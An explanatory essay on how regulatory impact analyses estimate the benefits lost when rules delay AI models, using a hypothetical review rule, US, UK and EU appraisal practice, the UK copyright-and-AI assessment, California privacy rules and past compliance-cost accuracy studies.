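# Estimating the benefits lost to AI rules when future uses are unknown

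## What a regulatory impact analysis counts

A regulatory impact analysis estimates the benefits and costs of a proposed government rule. The agency proposing the rule writes it before the rule takes effect. The term is American, and officials in Britain and the European Union call the same kind of document an impact assessment. Analysts put a money value on as many of the benefits and costs as they can, then compare the totals.

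A rule that slows the release of AI models will delay some useful products and prevent others. The value of those lost products and uses, called forgone benefits, is a cost that is unusually hard to estimate because nobody can list in advance everything that people would have done with a model that handles text, code and images. Suppose a government adopts a "review rule" that requires a six-month independent review before any developer releases a new general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that people can use for many different tasks.

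Governments write these analyses because rules, unlike public spending, impose costs that never pass through a budget. When an agency orders car makers to fit a new part, the makers pay for it and recover some of the cost from buyers, but no public account shows the total. An impact analysis estimates that cost, and the agency must compare its preferred option with others, including doing nothing. The analysis also gives people something specific to dispute. In 2023 the White House budget office published two drafts for comment, one on analysing rules and one on analysing federal spending. The draft on rules drew 4,492 comments, of which about 185 were both original and substantive, and the draft on spending drew 50. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, attributes the gap at least partly to industries that pay for rules directly and contest them.

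### The basic sum

The estimate compares a world with the rule to a world without it, called the baseline. Neither exists while the agency is doing the work, so the analyst has to model both. Economists call an estimate from this stage *ex ante* and a measurement from after the rule takes effect *ex post*. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) points out that even ex post, only the world with the rule can be observed. Every cost figure therefore stays partly hypothetical. If a developer would have spent $400,000 on outside testing without the review rule, only its spending above that amount counts as a cost of the rule.

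The terms for what an analysis counts in each world come from welfare economics, and one product can illustrate them. A firm plans to sell a transcription tool that runs on a new AI model, at $40 a year. About 40,000 customers would pay up to $100 a year for it, and another 60,000 would pay up to $50. Serving each customer costs the firm $25 a year.

Consumer surplus is what users would be willing to pay for a product minus what they do pay. Here it is $60 for each of the 40,000 keen customers and $10 for each of the others, or $3 million a year. Producer surplus is what sellers receive minus what it costs them to supply the product. Here it is $15 on each of 100,000 sales, or $1.5 million a year. The two surpluses add up to $4.5 million of value a year. The firm's revenue, $4 million, is the wrong measure of that value because it includes the cost of the resources the firm used and leaves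 out what customers gained beyond the price they paid.

The $25 is an opportunity cost. Economists measure the cost of a thing by the most valuable alternative given up for it, and the engineers and servers behind the tool could have done other work. The same test separates real costs from transfers, which move money from one party to another without using anything up. If the government charges developers a fee for the review, the fee is a cost only to the extent that it pays for reviewers' time.

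The review rule requires $1 million worth of work and delays the tool by six months. If customers have nothing comparable to use in the meantime, the delay eliminates half a year of surplus, worth $2.25 million. If the review also catches a flaw that would have done $5 million of harm, the net benefit (total benefits minus total costs) is $5 million − $1 million − $2.25 million, or $1.75 million. An analyst who left out the delay would report $4 million.

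Effects also arrive at different times, and analysts convert them to present values by discounting. A benefit B that arrives t years from now is worth B / (1 + r)^t today, where r is the annual discount rate. The net benefit of a rule over its whole life is the sum, across all years, of (benefits − costs) / (1 + r)^t. The choice of r can settle the answer. Let the flaw do its $5 million of damage ten years from now, with both costs still falling this year:

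| Discount rate | Present value of harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.10 million | +$0.85 million |
| 3% | $3.72 million | +$0.47 million |
| 7% | $2.54 million | −$0.71 million |

American guidance has used all three of these rates since 2023. A low rate does not always favour regulation. For example, if the review rule also slowed research that would have produced benefits in the 2040s, a low rate would increase that loss too.

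### The American framework

In the United States, the duty to write these analyses comes mainly from an executive order, which is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Presidents have imposed it in some form for more than forty years. The current version is *Executive Order 12866*, which Bill Clinton signed in September 1993. It requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of the available options and, unless a statute requires something else, choose the approach that maximises net benefits. They may adopt a rule only on a reasoned determination that its benefits "justify" its costs. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order required benefits to outweigh costs. Clinton's wording is looser and leaves room for effects that nobody can value in money.

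Agencies send their significant draft rules, each with an assessment of costs and benefits, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. If a rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or would materially harm a sector, jobs, competition or public health, the agency must quantify the costs and benefits of the rule and its serious alternatives as far as feasible. The review rule would easily meet that test.

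OIRA normally has 90 days to review a rule. OMB's director can extend this once by 30 days, and the agency's head can ask for longer. OIRA can send a rule back with written reasons, and if the agency and OIRA cannot agree, the president or vice president decides. After publication, the agency has to release its analysis and identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion, so anyone judging an estimate can see what changed during the review.

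The order binds federal agencies but not Congress or state legislatures, which can pass AI laws without the analysis it requires. It gives no one a right to sue over a bad analysis. For three decades it also excluded most of the work of independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Donald Trump extended it to them with another order in February 2025, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how they must comply.

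Agencies take their method from Circular A-4, guidance that OMB first issued in 2003. Cordes (2026), one of the peer reviewers of its revision, calls it a durable framework that has served six administrations. In November 2023, OMB replaced the original with a new *Circular No. A-4* (2023). The 2003 version prescribed discount rates of 7 percent for effects on investment and 3 percent for effects on consumption. OMB replaced both with a single 2 percent rate, which has wide support among economists and philosophers according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental data group EDGI.

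The new text also departed from the old in other ways, which Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) go through section by section in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies could count effects on people outside the United States in some cases. They could also weight benefits and costs by income, on the reasoning that an extra dollar means more to a poor household than to a rich one. With OMB's suggested elasticity of 1.4, a dollar to someone on half the median income would count about 2.6 times (2 to the power 1.4) as much as a dollar to someone at the median. Critics thought this went too far. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), which began as a comment to OMB on the draft, welcomes some of the changes but argues that others would have hidden from policymakers how a rule affects welfare.

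Trump's order of January 31, 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, capped the cost of new rules and directed OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 text. OMB did so in February, after the 2023 version had applied to proposed rules for about eleven months and to most final rules for about one. Trump also revoked the Biden order behind the revision, a decision that EPI's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* criticises. That order had doubled the $100 million threshold set in 1993, which now applies again.

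In late 2026, a US agency works under Executive Order 12866, as amended in 2025, and the 2003 Circular. OIRA is still active. Petersen (2026), in *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations*, reported on new guidance from the office in July. In November, Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, described the argument of two tax specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, for exempting tax and transfer rules from OIRA's cost-benefit requirement, which implies that the requirement was still in force. OMB changed the Circular twice in fifteen months, so it is worth checking for a newer version before citing it.

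The reversal matters for AI rules in particular. An agency that follows the 2003 text reports results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, and in the transcription example the rule is worth having at one rate but not at the other. The 2003 text also focuses on people in the United States, so an analysis of a delayed model would set aside foreign customers' lost uses. Both versions still require judgement and contain the warning that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula", which Robinson regards as one of the most important sentences in either.

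### Britain and the European Union

British departments write impact assessments based on the Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal manual, and an independent body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, has given opinions on the larger ones. In the EU, the European Commission writes an assessment for each legislative proposal it expects to have significant effects, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the draft. This practice covers laws as well as lesser rules. The Commission assessed the EU's AI Act this way, whereas an AI bill in Congress needs no such assessment.

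The principle is the same as in the United States, but much of the work is narrower in practice. Three consultants, Lorenzo Allio, Richard Meads and Yilmaz Argüden, argue in The Regulatory Review's *The True Value of Better Regulation Lies Beyond Simplification* that governments across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concentrate on compliance costs and paperwork. Officials usually use the standard cost model, in which they list the tasks that a rule imposes on a representative firm and apply a standard price to each. If the review rule meant 200 hours of paperwork per model at $100 an hour, and developers released 30 models a year, the estimated cost would be $600,000 a year. This estimate is simple and easy to explain to ministers, but it leaves out the delay to the transcription tool.

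### Two meanings of "forgone benefits"

When an agency weakens or repeals a rule, officials often use "forgone benefits" to mean the harm that the old rule would have prevented, rather than products lost because of a rule. "Forgone protection" is a clearer name for the prevented harm.

In the transcription example, the benefit forgone under the review rule is the $2.25 million of surplus that customers and the firm lose to the delay. Repealing the rule would recover that surplus and save the $1 million of review work, but it would give up $5 million of protection. A repeal document would list that $5 million as "forgone benefits," and someone who used it as an estimate of lost innovation would be counting a benefit of the rule as one of its costs.

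In October 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed a proposal to change emissions standards for oil and gas sites. The summary of its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) gives the gain in economic surplus from 2027 to 2050 in dollars and lists the increases in emissions in a separate table. A reader who notes only the dollar figure sees the savings without the lost protection. The law professor Dan Farber sees a wider pattern. His *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) argues that agencies under Trump overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back, and his *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026) calls EPA's claims of huge savings from repeals a house of cards.

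Whether an analyst counts the tool's delay as a cost or as a negative benefit makes no difference to net benefit, as Robinson notes, provided the sign is right. The choice does change the ratio of benefits to costs, which people like to quote. Counting the delay as a cost gives a ratio of 5 to 3.25, or about 1.5. Counting it as a negative benefit gives 2.75 to 1. Robinson would reserve "costs" for the inputs that a rule requires and put changes in people's welfare under benefits, which points to the higher ratio. Executive Order 12866 lists damage to productivity and to the working of markets among a rule's costs, which points to the lower one. Net benefit is $1.75 million either way, so it is the safer figure to compare.

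### Which costs reach the page

Little of this helps if analysts never estimate the lost products. Harrington and his co-authors, then at the research group Resources for the Future, took Jaffe and colleagues' (1995) list of the costs of environmental regulation and added a column on whether official analyses typically counted each one. The middle column below shows what each entry might mean for the review rule.

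| Cost category | Under the review rule | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct costs** | | |
| Firms' capital and operating spending | Test equipment, staff who prepare for the review | Yes |
| Public bodies' capital and operating spending | A public laboratory's spending on review of its own model | Yes |
| Government monitoring and enforcement | Inspectors' salaries | Rarely |
| Legal and other transaction costs | Contracts with reviewers | Sometimes |
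| Shifted management focus | Executives' time | No |
| Disrupted production | Engineers idle before launch | No |
| Waiting time | Time that users spend waiting | Sometimes |
| Side effects on other pollution, natural resources, maintenance and worker health | Few or none | Sometimes |
| Innovation that the rule stimulates (a negative cost) | Better testing tools | No |
| **Indirect costs** | | |
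| Product substitution | Customers move to older models | No |
| Discouraged investment | A start-up that never finds funding | No |
| Retarded innovation | Products that come late or never | No |
| Unemployment and plant closures | Layoffs at small developers | Sometimes |

Analysts routinely count little beyond what firms buy in order to comply. In the transcription example, they would count the $1 million of review work but miss the $2.25 million of lost surplus. The closest precedent on the list for counting delay is "waiting time". EPA's analysis of vehicle inspection programmes, for instance, included the time motorists spend queuing at testing stations. Analysts can value an hour in a queue using hourly earnings, but they have no equivalent way to value six months without a product that nobody has used yet.

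The law already calls for agencies to consider a rule's indirect costs. Executive Order 12866 covers adverse effects on productivity and competitiveness, and requires agencies to consider "incentives for innovation" when they design a rule. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 goes further and requires estimates to take indirect and transitional costs into account. Harrington and colleagues attribute the gaps in agencies' estimates mainly to a lack of credible information, and to a lack of staff and money to use the available data and models. They add that some costs only make sense to estimate for regulation as a whole, because no one can tell which of a hundred rules discouraged a given investment.

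Their column describes American environmental practice in the 1990s, so it may not fit an AI agency in 2026 in every detail. The complaint by Allio and his co-authors suggests that the habit has lasted, but their evidence for what it misses is weaker. For instance, they say that EU engine standards forced makers of farm machinery to divert 70 to 80 percent of their research and development, at a cost of more than €10 billion, but they do not explain how they got either figure. They also want businesses to supply data for future estimates, but regulated firms have a motive to overstate.

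Innovation appears twice in the table, once as something a rule holds back and once as something it stimulates, and analysts count neither effect. The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that environmental rules push firms into inventions that repay some or all of the cost of complying. Jaffe and others disputed this. In the AI case, the review rule might lead developers to build better automated tests that they use everywhere. So not all the blank cells represent costs, and an analyst who fills in only the losses is choosing to leave out possible gains. The benefits side also has blanks. Robinson reports that the analyses of many major US rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some contain no numbers for benefits at all.

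Estimates of the uncounted costs vary widely. Two studies from 1990 modelled the whole US economy and put the long-run social cost of regulation 30 to 50 percent above direct compliance spending. Other researchers have estimated how much a firm's total costs rise for each dollar it reports spending on pollution control. One study of the steel industry found a rise of as much as 12 dollars. Another, covering 11 industries, found a rise of 80 cents, which would mean that compliance brought savings elsewhere in the plant. Harrington and colleagues describe both results and warn that the economy-wide models have never been tested against real outcomes.

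This partly explains why people who argue over whether agencies understate or overstate the cost of rules often talk past each other, and why both sides can be right about the same rule. Those who think agencies understate costs point to the ones analysts leave out, especially lost innovation. Those who think agencies overstate costs point to the ones analysts do estimate, and Harrington and his co-authors found that more of these estimates were too high than too low.

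Harrington and his co-authors reason that if a rule falls on a single sector, its knock-on effects elsewhere in the economy are probably negligible. For most rules, this is a reasonable argument for ignoring indirect effects. It fits a rule on general-purpose AI models poorly, because one model's customers can include hospitals, banks, software firms and schools, and a delay to the model affects all of them at once.

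## Describing the world without the rule

To estimate what the review rule would cost, an analyst first has to forecast the baseline, the world without the rule. The present is easier to observe, and using it as the baseline may do little harm for a rule on boilers, since next year's boilers will look much like this year's. AI changes too quickly for that. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment on copyright reform, reports that the share of British firms using some form of AI rose from 16 to 25 percent in the year to January 2026. A baseline fixed at the start of that year would have missed more than a third of the firms using AI at the end of it.

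### The review rule in numbers

From here on, the review rule example uses fixed figures instead of the small sums that explained the terms earlier. Without the rule, developers would release ten new general-purpose models a year. Each year's new models would add $8 billion to the annual value that users get from known uses, such as writing code or transcribing meetings. If that value started at $40 billion a year, it would reach $48 billion after one year and $56 billion after two. These figures exclude uses that nobody can name yet, which need separate treatment.

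With the rule, each model waits six months for an independent review, and its developer spends an estimated $20 million on complying.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 10 a year |
| Independent review | 6 months before each release |
| Compliance cost | $20 million per release, $200 million a year |
| Value of new models in known uses | Each year's releases add $8 billion to annual value |

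All of these numbers are invented. An analyst at a real agency would have to defend each one, and most of the argument would be about what developers and users would have done without the rule.

### What would have happened anyway

The $8 billion depends on how fast models improve and how fast people adopt them, and these rates can differ. Research for the UK's technology department found that the main barriers to adopting AI were the lack of an identified business need and limited skills. A firm that has not found a use for last year's model loses little if this year's is delayed. Assuming that every improvement creates value on release day therefore overstates the value the review holds back, while assuming that adoption stays at today's level understates it.

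A rule's effect is only what it adds, so the analyst also needs to know what developers already do, whether by choice or because another law requires it. The $20 million compliance cost therefore covers only spending beyond the testing a developer would do without the rule. Similarly, if a developer already holds a model back for two months of testing and can run the six-month review at the same time, the rule delays release by four months. The running example treats all six months as additional delay.

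An analyst has to make the same assumptions about existing practice when estimating costs and benefits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) sets out a baseline for proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The baseline assumes that the state's economy grows as its finance department forecasts, and it accounts for privacy laws that already apply, including federal and foreign ones. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024), two consultants working for the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the agency used this baseline for costs but not for benefits. The agency attributed most of the loss from projects that firms might abandon after a risk assessment to existing law, which implied the same duty. Yet it credited the new rules with enormous savings from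 those assessments and audits. If firms would have done the assessments and audits anyway, the savings belong in the baseline too.

Genest and Williams also found a mistake in the agency's forecast of cybercrime, which it needed to value the crime its rules would prevent. Losses from corporate data breaches had grown a little more than sixfold between 2016 and 2023. The agency divided the total increase by eight years, got 66 percent a year, and compounded that rate into the future. The correct compound rate, over seven years of growth, is 30 percent. Over the thirteen years to 2036, growth of 30 percent a year multiplies losses by about 30, while growth of 66 percent multiplies them by more than 700. Correcting the rates for all seven types of crime cut the baseline loss in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. The consultants added that firms facing losses on the agency's original scale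 would have worked hard to prevent them even without a rule.

A national rule also changes less when the same models come out elsewhere regardless. *AI and Copyright* (2025), a briefing from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, distinguishes policies that affect only whether developers build models in the UK from those that also affect whether people in the UK can use them, and from a few that could in principle change AI development worldwide. If a policy only moves training to another country, British users still get the models, and most of AI's general benefits and harms are the same with or without it. The review rule reaches further because it governs release. In the running example, the $8 billion is the value to users in the country that adopts the rule, and people abroad get new models on time. If developers delayed their releases everywhere,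 foreign users would also lose out, and whether their losses counted would depend on the government's guidance.

Users who cannot yet get a new model keep the old one, switch to a rival that has already passed review, or do the work by hand. They lose the difference in value between the new model and the best of those alternatives. The $8 billion accounts for the old models because it measures what new ones add to them. The $40 billion in the example above is the full value of AI in use, so treating it as the loss would count the value of models that the rule leaves in service.

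### The British copyright assessment

The British government had to make all of these choices when it considered how copyright law should treat AI training. Developers train models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. British law lets people copy works for text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large collections), but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in the UK usually needs permission. In December 2024 the government consulted on four options, and Parliament then required it to assess the economic effects of each. It published the assessment on 18 March 2026.

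| Option | Commercial training in the UK | Models trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | Developers usually need a licence | Legal status partly disputed, with an appeal pending |
| 1. Strengthen copyright | Developers always need a licence and must disclose their training data | Must have complied with UK copyright law to be available in the UK |
| 2. Broad exception | No licence for works that the developer can lawfully access | No new copyright requirement |
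| 3. Exception with opt-out | No licence unless the right holder has reserved the work, and developers must disclose training data | No new copyright requirement, though disclosure rules may apply |

Officials used two versions of Option 0 as baselines. In one, developers keep training AI models in countries with looser rules, and the British market for licences to publicly available works stays small. In the other, that market grows because of court rulings or new laws abroad, or better tools for blocking web crawlers.

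The choice between them changes the effect of every other option. In the first world, a broad exception would take little from British creators, since few developers would be paying them for such works anyway, and it would give little to foreign developers, who could already train elsewhere. In the second world, it would cost creators significant income, but it would also make Britain more attractive to developers, because other countries would have become stricter. The same reform therefore has larger costs and larger benefits in the second world, and an assessment with a single baseline would not have shown this.

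Option 1 would apply British copyright law to any AI model available in the UK, wherever the developer trained it. Officials warned that if licences cost too much relative to British revenue, some foreign developers might release their models late or leave the market. They cited Meta, which in 2024 cancelled the EU release of one of its Llama models and blamed unpredictable regulation. They also noted that developers had not pulled out in response to the EU's transparency requirements, and that there was little evidence on how licence costs would compare with UK revenue. Withdrawals would also reduce the benefits of Option 1, because developers would not pay British right holders for models they withdrew from the UK.

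If leading models did leave, British users might have to rely on less capable ones. The loss would then be the gap in quality between the two, and the assessment has no estimate of that gap. It does have projections for AI as a whole, and these are very wide. Officials measured the AI sector by its gross value added (GVA), the value of its output minus what it buys from other businesses. They started from £11.8 billion in 2024 and applied growth of 10 to 40 percent a year, a range they drew from earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. Six years of growth at those rates gives £20–90 billion in 2030. Two other growth rates in the assessment's footnotes give results outside that range:

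| Annual growth | Source of the rate | AI sector GVA in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Railways | £19 billion |
| 10% | Bottom of the official range | £21 billion |
| 40% | Mobile telecoms, top of the official range | £89 billion |
| 79% | The UK AI sector itself, 2022–24 | £388 billion |

Officials also used an OECD estimate of productivity gains to calculate that adopting AI across the economy could add £55–140 billion to GVA in 2030. Neither range measures the effect of copyright law. About 1 percent of businesses reported that legal risks around copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI, which suggests that most adoption would go ahead under current law. Officials usually kept the total gains separate from the effect of copyright law. However, their summary of Option 1 puts the full £55–140 billion next to the possible withdrawal of leading models, and a hurried reader could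 mistake the whole sum for the loss from that withdrawal.

The government put no money value on the costs or benefits of any option. It said the evidence and the international context were changing quickly, and promised a full assessment with any future legislation. It also named no preferred option, although it had favoured Option 3 in the consultation. The law firm RPC reports in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* that 81 percent of respondents wanted stronger copyright and only 3 percent supported the exception with an opt-out. Those shares are a poor guide to public opinion because many responses repeated or built on template letters, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

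Declining to monetise was defensible because nobody knew how many models would leave, for how long, or what British firms would use instead. Multiplying a guess by £140 billion would have produced a precise-looking number with no evidence for its main input. But ministers were given only the direction of each effect, not its size, so they could not tell whether a likely gain for publishers was larger than a possible loss for everyone else.

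### A forecast set against a record

The culture department had also commissioned a cost-benefit analysis of the same options for the decade to 2035, which it regards as sensitive and has not published. Ruth Towse, an economist formerly at Bournemouth University who had a minor role in the work, gives a broad outline in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*. According to her outline, stronger protection for creative industries leads to slower growth, because those industries grow more slowly than AI is projected to.

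Towse doubts that this result means much. Statisticians have measured the creative industries for more than twenty years, whereas the data on the British AI sector cover about two. The comparison therefore sets optimistic forecasts for AI against an actual record for the creative industries, and AI comes out ahead. She argues that two years of data in such a new area cannot support the £20–90 billion projection. She is only partly right, because officials took their growth rates from older technologies, but the short record does affect their starting point. AI output more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, so the same growth rates applied from 2023 would have given a range for 2030 of at most about £12–62 billion.

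The choice of 2035 as an end date matters for similar reasons. Towse observes that ten years may be sensible for such an uncertain technology, or may capture a bubble before it bursts. She also thinks the analysts paid too little attention to buyers. A consumer survey for the study found that people prefer creative work by humans, and another found that they would pay less as AI's share in a work rose. If that lasts, a forecast based on producers' enthusiasm will overstate what AI-made books and films are worth. Averages across the creative industries also hide large differences. One set of estimates she quotes puts 65 percent of publishing's projected output in 2030 at risk from AI, but only 9 percent of the output of music and performing arts. She does not want governments to ignore such analyses, since they expose the assumptions behind a result, but an error in any one of those assumptions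 can invalidate the whole analysis.

### Consultants on both sides

Industry groups were more willing to publish numbers. Microsoft hired the consultancy Public First, which surveyed 1,000 British businesses and modelled what AI would contribute to GDP in 2035 under four copyright regimes. It estimated £510 billion a year with a full exception for commercial data mining, and £290 billion if developers need licences for all copyright material. *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position*, by the commentator James O'Malley, puts the larger figure at about 15 percent of GDP. The headline result was the £220 billion difference, a 43 percent reduction.

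The £220 billion is the difference between the most permissive regime and the most restrictive one. None of the four scenarios leaves current British law unchanged, so the figure cannot be the cost of doing nothing. The restrictive scenario assumes that new models reach Britain later than the EU and that everyday AI products work less well in Britain. The size of the loss depends on the projected total as much as on the percentage. Even the lowest figure for 2035 is twice the top of the government's range for 2030, and 43 percent of the government's £140 billion would be only £60 billion. Public First acknowledges leaving out the extra licence income that right holders would get under stricter rules, and thinks it unlikely to make up the loss.

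Three publishing bodies hired another consultancy, Oliver & Ohlbaum, to review this model and two others that supported an exception. The News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026) presents the findings. According to the review, all three studies treat copyright as the main constraint on AI and leave out skills, computing capacity, energy and land. They also leave out the growing market for licences and any losses in the creative industries, which contribute £146 billion to the economy. That figure is a weak one to set against the claimed gains from AI, because it includes some of the firms that would make those gains. IT, software and computer services, a category that contains much of the AI sector, accounts for £62 billion of it.

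On the same day, CCIA, which had commissioned one of the three studies, published a reply by its British director, Matthew Sinclair. *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026) argues that each study estimates one effect as evidence for a full government appraisal, and that none claims to be an appraisal. Sinclair also denies that the studies ignore other constraints. Two of them measure changes from existing activity, which already reflects energy prices and the supply of skills. The third, by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, assumes that the other obstacles to investment go away, which Sinclair considers reasonable because the government had promised to remove them.

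Sinclair is right about the first two, since a percentage change from today's investment already reflects today's energy prices. The third study is more vulnerable because it assumes away every other obstacle, which is bound to make copyright look decisive. The CCIA study has a different weakness. Its estimate that investment would be 17 to 38 percent lower without an exception draws on a survey of people who work in or invest in British AI. Two-thirds of them said that projects would have to move abroad if other countries protected data mining and the UK did not. People who want an exception have a reason to say so, and nobody has tested their predictions about their own behaviour.

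The trade body's 2025 briefing also weakens the larger claims of its allies. If an exception mostly changes where developers train models, and British firms can use the models either way, then most of AI's contribution to GDP depends little on whether the exception exists. The exception would still matter for narrower uses, such as a bank that wants to adapt a model to British data on British computers. Public First tried to include such work, but its headline estimate does not separate the value of that work from the cost of the assumed delays.

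### Charging one rule with the whole of AI

The most common error in estimating forgone benefits is to attribute all of AI's forecast economic benefits to the absence of one rule. Genest and Williams made this error in the same memo that corrected the California agency's arithmetic. They fairly complained that they found no discussion of the rule's effect on incentives for innovation, which state law requires such analyses to consider. To suggest what was missing, they cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent over ten years, and calculated that 7 percent of California's GDP would be $400 billion a year by 2036. They concluded that policies that stifled "even a small fraction" of the use of automated decision-making would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* repeats the argument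 for a wider audience.

The 7 percent compares a world with AI to a world without it, but California was not proposing to do without AI. The right comparison was between California with AI and its existing privacy laws and the same state with some additional duties for firms. The argument depends on the size of the "small fraction", for which the consultants give no evidence. It would have to be 2.5 percent to produce a loss of $10 billion and 10 percent to produce $40 billion. Anyone could make the same claim about any rule that touches AI, and if thirty rules each removed 5 percent of AI's expected contribution, the combined loss would be one and a half times that contribution.

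The rules also covered far less than the forecast did. The $400 billion includes software, drug research and everything else that AI might improve, while the provisions mainly gave people notice of automated decisions and a right to opt out of them. Someone who opts out still gets a decision, usually from a human, so the loss is the extra cost or lower quality of that decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency also narrowed the rules before adopting them. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it deleted the term "artificial intelligence" and limited the automated-decision provisions to significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or healthcare, that a business makes without human involvement. It also excluded advertising.

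A better estimate would replace the "small fraction" with three fractions: the share of AI's value that comes from decisions the rule covers, the share of people who would opt out, and the share of value lost when a human decides instead. With invented values of 5, 10 and 30 percent, the loss is 0.15 percent of $400 billion, or $600 million a year. Values of 20, 30 and 50 percent give $12 billion. A loss above $10 billion is possible, but only if the rule covers a large part of AI's value, many people opt out and human decisions are much worse. Opt-out rates under California's existing privacy law would have been a starting point for estimating how many people would opt out.

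## How accurate past compliance cost estimates were

After setting the baseline, the analyst can turn to compliance cost, which agencies have the most practice estimating. For the review rule, this cost is $20 million per release, or $200 million a year. A real agency would get its figure from engineers, consultants and the regulated firms. Researchers have compared forecast and actual compliance costs for a few dozen rules, most of them about pollution or workplace safety.

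### Twenty-five rules, before and after

Later reviews have borrowed much of their method from the comparison that Harrington and colleagues published in 1999. Harrington's team searched the literature, talked to more than 50 specialists, and kept only rules for which a regulatory agency had estimated the cost in advance and someone, usually an academic or an independent analyst, had later studied the real cost in some detail. Several specialists were sure that such evidence existed for particular rules, but the team could not find it. The final set contained ten rules from EPA, eight from OSHA (the US workplace safety regulator), four from California and three from other countries.

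The later studies measured costs in too many different ways to average meaningfully, so the researchers sorted the estimates into groups. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's own error range or within 25 percent of its single best figure. They judged accuracy separately for how much pollution, exposure or traffic each rule removed, the cost per unit removed, and the total cost.

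| | Estimate too high | Accurate | Too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract reports that 12 estimates of total cost were too high and 6 too low. The 6 appears to be a mistake, since it is the count of underestimates for cost per unit. The results table and the rule-by-rule appendix both show total cost exceeding the estimate for only two rules, a ban on the pesticide aldicarb and a safety standard for powered platforms. The better figures to cite are from the journal version that Harrington and colleagues published in 2000, which expanded the set to 28 rules and found total cost overestimated for 14 and underestimated for 3.

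### Cost per unit and number of units

A rule's total cost is the cost per unit multiplied by the number of units, so an error in either throws off the total. For the 18 federal rules, the unit cost estimates were too high six times, too low six times and accurate six times, which shows no overall bias. But EPA and OSHA expected their rules to reduce pollution or exposure by more than they did in nine cases, and by less in only one. Much of the apparent overestimate of federal costs therefore came from rules that did less than the agency had expected, and the 1999 paper notes that society got less as well as paying less.

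Four invented outcomes for the review rule show why this matters. The agency expected ten releases a year at $20 million each.

| What happens | Releases reviewed | Cost per release | Total | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find cheaper ways to test | 10 | $10 million | $100 million | As expected |
| Developers release fewer models than forecast | 5 | $20 million | $100 million | About half |
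| Half the developers ignore the rule | 5 | $20 million | $100 million | About half |
| Fewer releases, and each review costs double | 5 | $40 million | $200 million | About half |

A newspaper could report the first three cases as proof that the agency had estimated twice the true cost, but only the first is a bargain. In the last case, the agency's total is right even though both of its inputs were wrong.

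Cost estimates for real rules were wrong in similar ways. Steel firms spent far less on OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard than the agency predicted, mainly because many did not fully comply. EPA expected its 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then allowed farmers in several southern states to use another weedkiller, paraquat, and they saved around $400,000 a year, though paraquat has environmental drawbacks of its own. OSHA based its cost estimate for workplace lead on new engineering controls, but employers handed out protective gear instead. They spent less than predicted, and lead exposure still exceeded the legal limit as of 1994.

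Agencies did consistently overestimate unit costs for rules that used economic incentives. These rules put a price on pollution or traffic, or let firms trade permits, and left each firm or driver to decide how to respond. Eight of the 25 rules were of this kind, and agencies overestimated the unit costs of seven. The data on the eighth, the phase-out of leaded petrol, were too thin to tell. Firms that can choose how, when and where to cut pollution will look for the cheapest cuts, and officials cannot predict what they will find. Drivers also responded more than planners expected. Singapore's charge for entering the city centre was meant to reduce morning traffic by 25 to 30 percent and reduced it by between a third and a half.

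The eight incentive rules are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Such rules make up a tiny fraction of all regulation, but economists like to study them, and permit prices make that easy. Harrington and colleagues worry that they may have picked rules especially prone to overestimates. According to their appendix, the unit cost estimates for the other 17 rules were too high five times, too low six times and accurate six times. The review rule belongs with those 17 because it requires every developer to do the same thing for the same length of time.

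### Sulphur dioxide

The most often cited example is an incentive rule, the cap Congress set in 1990 on sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations. Utilities received allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, which they could sell or save for later years. Before the programme began, industry estimated the cost at up to $1,500 a ton. Allowances traded at about $75 in 1997 and about $150 when Harrington and colleagues were writing, a tenth of the highest estimate or less.

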